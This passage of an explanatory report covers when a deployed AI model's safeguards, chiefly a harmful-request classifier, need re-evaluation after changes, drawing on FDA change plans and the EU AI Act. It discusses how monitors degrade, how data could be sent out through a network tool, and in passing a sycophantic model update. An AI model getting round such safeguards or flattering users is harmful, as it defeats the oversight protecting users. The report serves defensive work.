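To avoid this, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) invites manufacturers to submit a plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

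- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance explains how to handle each change. If the plan lists the change and the manufacturer follows the protocol, it can release the change and record what it did. If it departs from the protocol for a listed change, it will probably have to apply again. The ordinary rules apply to any change the plan doesn't list.

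The protocol must state acceptance criteria in advance, and the FDA counts a failure to meet them as a deviation from the plan. A manufacturer can't simply lower the pass mark after seeing the results, because changing the plan generally requires a new review. The FDA also recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on more data from the same kinds of patients or accepting the same type of image from another make of scanner. The final guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

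The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance don't count as substantial.

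The invented company could write such a plan for retraining its classifier every three months. The old classifier missed 40 of 2,000 harmful requests. If the plan allowed a retrained classifier at most 40 misses on 2,000 new harmful requests, a classifier exactly as good as the old one would fail about 46% of the time by chance.

It would be better to base the pass mark on the highest miss rate the company can accept, 3%. If it accepted only versions that miss at most 47 of the 2,000, a version with a true miss rate of 3% or more would have less than a 5% chance of passing, and one as good as the old classifier would pass about 88% of the time. The plan should also limit the number of attempts. If engineers could keep retraining and testing on new requests until a version passed, there would be roughly a 13% chance that at least one of their first three versions would pass even if all three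 had a true miss rate of 3%.

A plan like this covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. It would not have required a new test of Epic's sepsis alarm during the first wave of COVID-19, when the patients and hospitals changed.

### What each trigger misses

These rules use four kinds of trigger, and each has a weakness:

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Full assessment every six months under the Code | Failures that begin soon after an assessment |
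| Size of the change | A set increase in training compute | Small changes with large effects |
| Kind of change | New tools under the Code; changes listed in an FDA plan | Kinds that nobody listed, and changes made by other people |
| Evidence of harm | Serious incidents and near misses under the Code | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

Suppose the company tests its classifier every six months, and between two tests the share of harmful requests that are long jumps from 10% to 50%. The classifier then misses 60 harmful requests a month instead of 20. On average, the next test is three months away, and by then the classifier has missed 120 more harmful requests than it would have without the change.

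The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it requires a new evaluation, because a safeguard can depend on a single setting, such as the token limit that kept Leong's reasoning models from returning a score. A list of the kinds of change that require evaluation would include changes to such settings only if somebody had thought of them. The company might also not learn about a change that someone else makes, such as a new email function in the calendar tool.

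Waiting for evidence of harm before re-evaluating a safety measure means somebody gets hurt first, and the evidence may never appear. Anthropic's supposedly isolated test machines had internet access for months before the company discovered it.

The Code combines all four triggers, which is sensible because they fail in different circumstances. An FDA plan relies mainly on the kind of change. The company should use all four triggers to decide when to look at a change, but it can't use them to decide what to test.

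### A procedure based on the six conditions

In change impact analysis, engineers who maintain safety-critical software record which safety claims depend on which parts of a system. When a part changes, they follow those links to find the claims that need checking. A record that the unprotected velocity variable depended on Ariane 4's flight path would have led engineers to the fault when the flight path changed for Ariane 5.

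The company already has most of such a record in the table that supports its claim about the classifier. It needs to add the components on which each of the six conditions depends. For example, what the classifier reads depends on the web page, the software that passes requests along, and the tokenizer. The response to a flag depends on the reviewers, the blocking software and the tools on the allowlist. For each change, the company can then go through these steps:

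1. **Describe the change by its effects.** "New calendar version" isn't enough. The description should cover anything the assistant, the tools or the users can now read, reach or send that they couldn't before.
2. **Mark the conditions it touches.** If nobody can tell whether a change touches a condition, the company should assume that it does.
3. **Look for a proof or a calculated bound that still applies.** A proof applies only if its assumptions about the environment remain true. A bound applies only if the company knows how the mix of inputs has changed and the test contained those kinds of input.
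4. **If there isn't one, find the smallest test that would settle the question.** The company should know beforehand which results would lead it to launch and which would stop it. If every possible result leads to the same decision, there is no point in running the test.
5. **Set limits until the result is in.** The company can keep the old version running, refuse the new kind of input or leave a tool off the allowlist. For a change that it didn't choose, such as a new mix of requests, it needs a deadline too.
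6. **Record the decision, the evidence and the name of the person who made it.**

Some changes need a full evaluation, with new test cases for every condition, because changes that are harmless separately can cause failures in combination. A reasonable rule is to run one whenever a change touches four or more of the six conditions, or when the company can't describe the effects of the change well enough to complete the second step. The threshold of four is a judgement, and a company with more dangerous tools might choose two.

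The person who decides whether a change requires a new evaluation should not be the one who wants to launch. The Code describes an arrangement in which a senior manager who supports and monitors the handling of risk "must not also be responsible" for research or product development. A small company without a spare senior manager can ask an engineer from another team to sign off on the decision.

The company should also check these decisions, for example by testing a random sample of the changes it judged not to need a test. If it tested 59 such changes and all were harmless, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of these judgements were wrong.

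### Eight changes to the assistant

The table applies this procedure to eight changes. Its second column lists the conditions by number: inputs (1), right answers (2), what the classifier reads (3), the response to a flag (4), evasion (5) and acceptable failures (6).

| Change | Conditions | Verdict | Reason | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New page layout | 3, possibly | No new evaluation | If the classifier receives the same text as before, it gives the same scores | Launch after comparing the text |
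| Half of harmful requests are long | 6 | Recalculate | The old data already give a miss rate of about 6%, above the 3% limit | Refuse long requests |
| Support for Welsh | 1, 3, 4 | Targeted test | The old test contained no Welsh | Refuse requests in Welsh |
| Context limit raised from 10,000 to a million tokens | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Full evaluation | Nothing in the old test was nearly so long | Keep the old limit |
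| Updated model under a probe | 3 | Targeted test | The same request may now get a different score | Keep the old model and probe |
| Tool with network access | 4 | New proof and tests of the environment | The assistant may now be able to send data out | Leave the tool off the allowlist |
| Half as many reviewers | 4, 6 | Recalculate | Reviewers could handle 150 flags a day, but there are about 200 | Keep the present number |
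| New forbidden category | 2 | Targeted test | The old labels don't reflect the new rule | Delay the new rule, or refuse the whole topic |

**A change to the page layout** needs only a small check. Engineers can send 50 stored requests through the old and new pages and confirm that the classifier receives exactly the same text. A new layout can also change how people write. A bigger text box may encourage longer requests, so the company should watch request lengths for a few weeks.

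The rise in long requests doesn't require a new test because the result wouldn't change the decision. The estimate is 6%, and even the lower end of its 95% interval, about 3.8%, is above the limit. The company should instead spend the money on developing and testing a better classifier for long requests.

**Welsh** needs only a small test. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests each month will be in Welsh and the rest will follow the old mix. If the old miss rate is 2.7%, the top of its interval, the company can expect about 26 misses among the other 950. That leaves room for about four misses among the 50 in Welsh, or just under 9%. If the classifier catches all of 33 separately written Welsh requests, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 9% of them.

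However, 33 requests would show only that the company's total stays within its limit, not that the classifier works as well in Welsh as in English. To support a claim that the classifier misses fewer than 2% of harmful Welsh requests, the company would need to test 149 of them and find no misses. It should also include some long requests, in case the classifier reaches its length limit before the end of the text, and have at least one reviewer who reads Welsh.

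**The larger context limit** lets the assistant take in far more text at once, and the company would drop its limit of 3,000 words per request to make use of it. Before running a full evaluation, the company can try a test that might rule out the change within a day. Engineers take 20 harmful requests that the classifier already catches and surround each with almost a million tokens of harmless text. If the classifier misses most of them, as Google DeepMind's attention probe missed most long attacks, the company can reject the change without a full evaluation. If it catches all 20, the company knows only that the miss rate on such requests is probably below 14%.

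Even with a perfect classifier, reviewers would struggle with the length of flagged conversations. A million-token conversation is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The company would therefore also need a reliable way to show reviewers the part that matters.

The updated model needs a new probe threshold and then the same tests as any other model update, including tests of the model's own refusals.

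The tool with network access changes what the assistant could do if the classifier failed, so testing the classifier on more requests wouldn't help. The company may be able to restore its guarantee by limiting the tool to a fixed list of addresses that the company controls. It would then have to prove that every connection is checked against the list, and try to bypass that check.

**Halving the number of reviewers** would add about 50 flags a day to the backlog. After a month, 1,500 flags would be waiting, which is ten days' work. The company could raise the classifier's threshold to produce fewer flags, but this would increase misses. It would need to aim for about 120 flags a day so that a normal busy day doesn't exceed 150. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.26%, and the miss rate would rise to about 3.3%, above the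 limit. The reviewers would also have much less time to check passed requests for misses.

**Adding a forbidden category**, such as instructions for home-made fireworks, means the company has to write new test requests for it and relabel the old harmless ones, because a few may now count as harmful. If the company then retrains the classifier to recognise fireworks, every score may change, so it has to repeat all the old tests.

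It could avoid this by adding a second classifier that flags only requests about fireworks. The first would keep its old scores and still flag every request it used to, so the miss rate on the old categories couldn't rise as long as the reviewers kept up. A second classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would add about 33 flags a day, which the reviewers could handle. For this reason, changes that can only make a safeguard stricter are often much easier to approve.

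### The cost of testing every change

Suppose the company makes 200 changes a year, and it takes ten minutes to write and check one harmful test request. A new set of 2,000 requests would take 333 hours. No company of this size would write a new set for every change, because that would take about 67,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of around 40 people.

If engineers reran the old requests after all 200 changes, the classifier would score 400,000 extra requests a year, about 3% of its normal traffic. The work involved in testing is a good reason not to write new tests for every change, but it hardly justifies skipping the old ones. The company should automate the old tests and run them after every change, even when the procedure requires no other testing.

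The old tests don't cover new kinds of input, and engineers who see the results 200 times a year will gradually fit the classifier to the requests in those tests. The company should keep some harmful requests secret from the engineers and use them only in full evaluations.

### Small changes that add up

If each of 20 changes raises the miss rate by 0.1 percentage points, the rate goes from 2% to 4%, well above the limit, even though no single change looks worrying.

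Testing the changes one at a time is an impractical way to detect this rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1%, using separate samples for the old and new versions, the company would need over 300,000 harmful requests per version. To detect the full rise from 2% to 4%, it would need about 1,100 per version. Running the same requests through both versions would reduce these numbers, but the larger rise would still be much easier to detect.

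The company should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully evaluated, not the one immediately before it. The FDA has a similar rule for new devices that a manufacturer presents as equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The manufacturer can use a changed version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

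Between full evaluations, the company can keep an account of how much worse its classifier might have become. Let m₀ be the miss rate at the last full evaluation and mₖ the rate after k changes. Then

mₖ − m₀ = (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (mₖ − mₖ₋₁)

If the company has an upper limit for each term on the right, the sum of those limits is an upper limit on the total rise. This works even when changes interact, provided that engineers measure each change on a system that already includes all the earlier ones. Testing each change on the original system could miss an interaction like the one OpenAI suspects in its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

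The company then charges every change to a budget:

- If a proof or an exact comparison shows that the miss rate can't rise, the charge is zero.
- If the company has calculated the rise, the charge is the calculated figure.
- If it has run a test, the charge is the largest rise that the result leaves plausible.
- If it has only an engineer's opinion that the change is harmless, the charge is 0.1 points.

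The last figure is arbitrary, but it means that relying on an opinion uses up some of the budget. When the next change would take the total over the budget, the company runs a full evaluation and resets the total to zero.

The budget depends on the last full evaluation, and a larger evaluation allows more changes before the next one. With 40 misses in 2,000 harmful requests, the top of the interval is 2.7%, which leaves only 0.3 points below the limit of 3%. One or two changes would use that up. If the company had tested 10,000 requests and found 200 misses, the top of the interval would be about 2.3% and the budget 0.7 points.

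With the larger test, the account might look like this after several months:

| Change | Evidence | Charge (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New page layout | The classifier receives identical text | 0 | 0 |
| Long requests go from 10% to 12% of harmful ones | Calculation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Classifier moved to new hardware | No verdict changed on 10,000 harmful requests | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Automatic spelling correction before the classifier | Engineer's opinion | 0.10 | 0.33 |
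| Welsh becomes 5% of harmful requests | 59 caught, none missed | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| New version of the tokenizer | Of 10,000 harmful requests, 12 newly missed and 2 newly caught | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Another change that rested on an opinion would bring the total to 0.74, so the company would have to run a full evaluation before making it. The company could also test the spelling correction on the stored requests, which would probably reduce the 0.10 counted for that correction and so postpone the full evaluation.

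The total isn't a strict guarantee, because each tested charge has some chance of being too low, and the opinions might be too low as well. A calculation may also rest on a figure that the company can only estimate, such as the share of harmful requests that are long. The total also leaves out people who learn to get past the classifier while the company changes nothing. The company could add a monthly charge for them, but any figure would be a guess. At 0.1 points a month, this charge alone would use up the budget of 0.7 in seven months, close to the six months in the Code.

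Each safeguard needs its own limit on how much can change before a new evaluation, because a change that has no effect on the classifier may weaken the model's refusals. No such limit works for the allowlist, because its guarantee depends on whether certain facts about the environment are true. If a company finds a way around the gate, it has to close that route before the assistant runs again.
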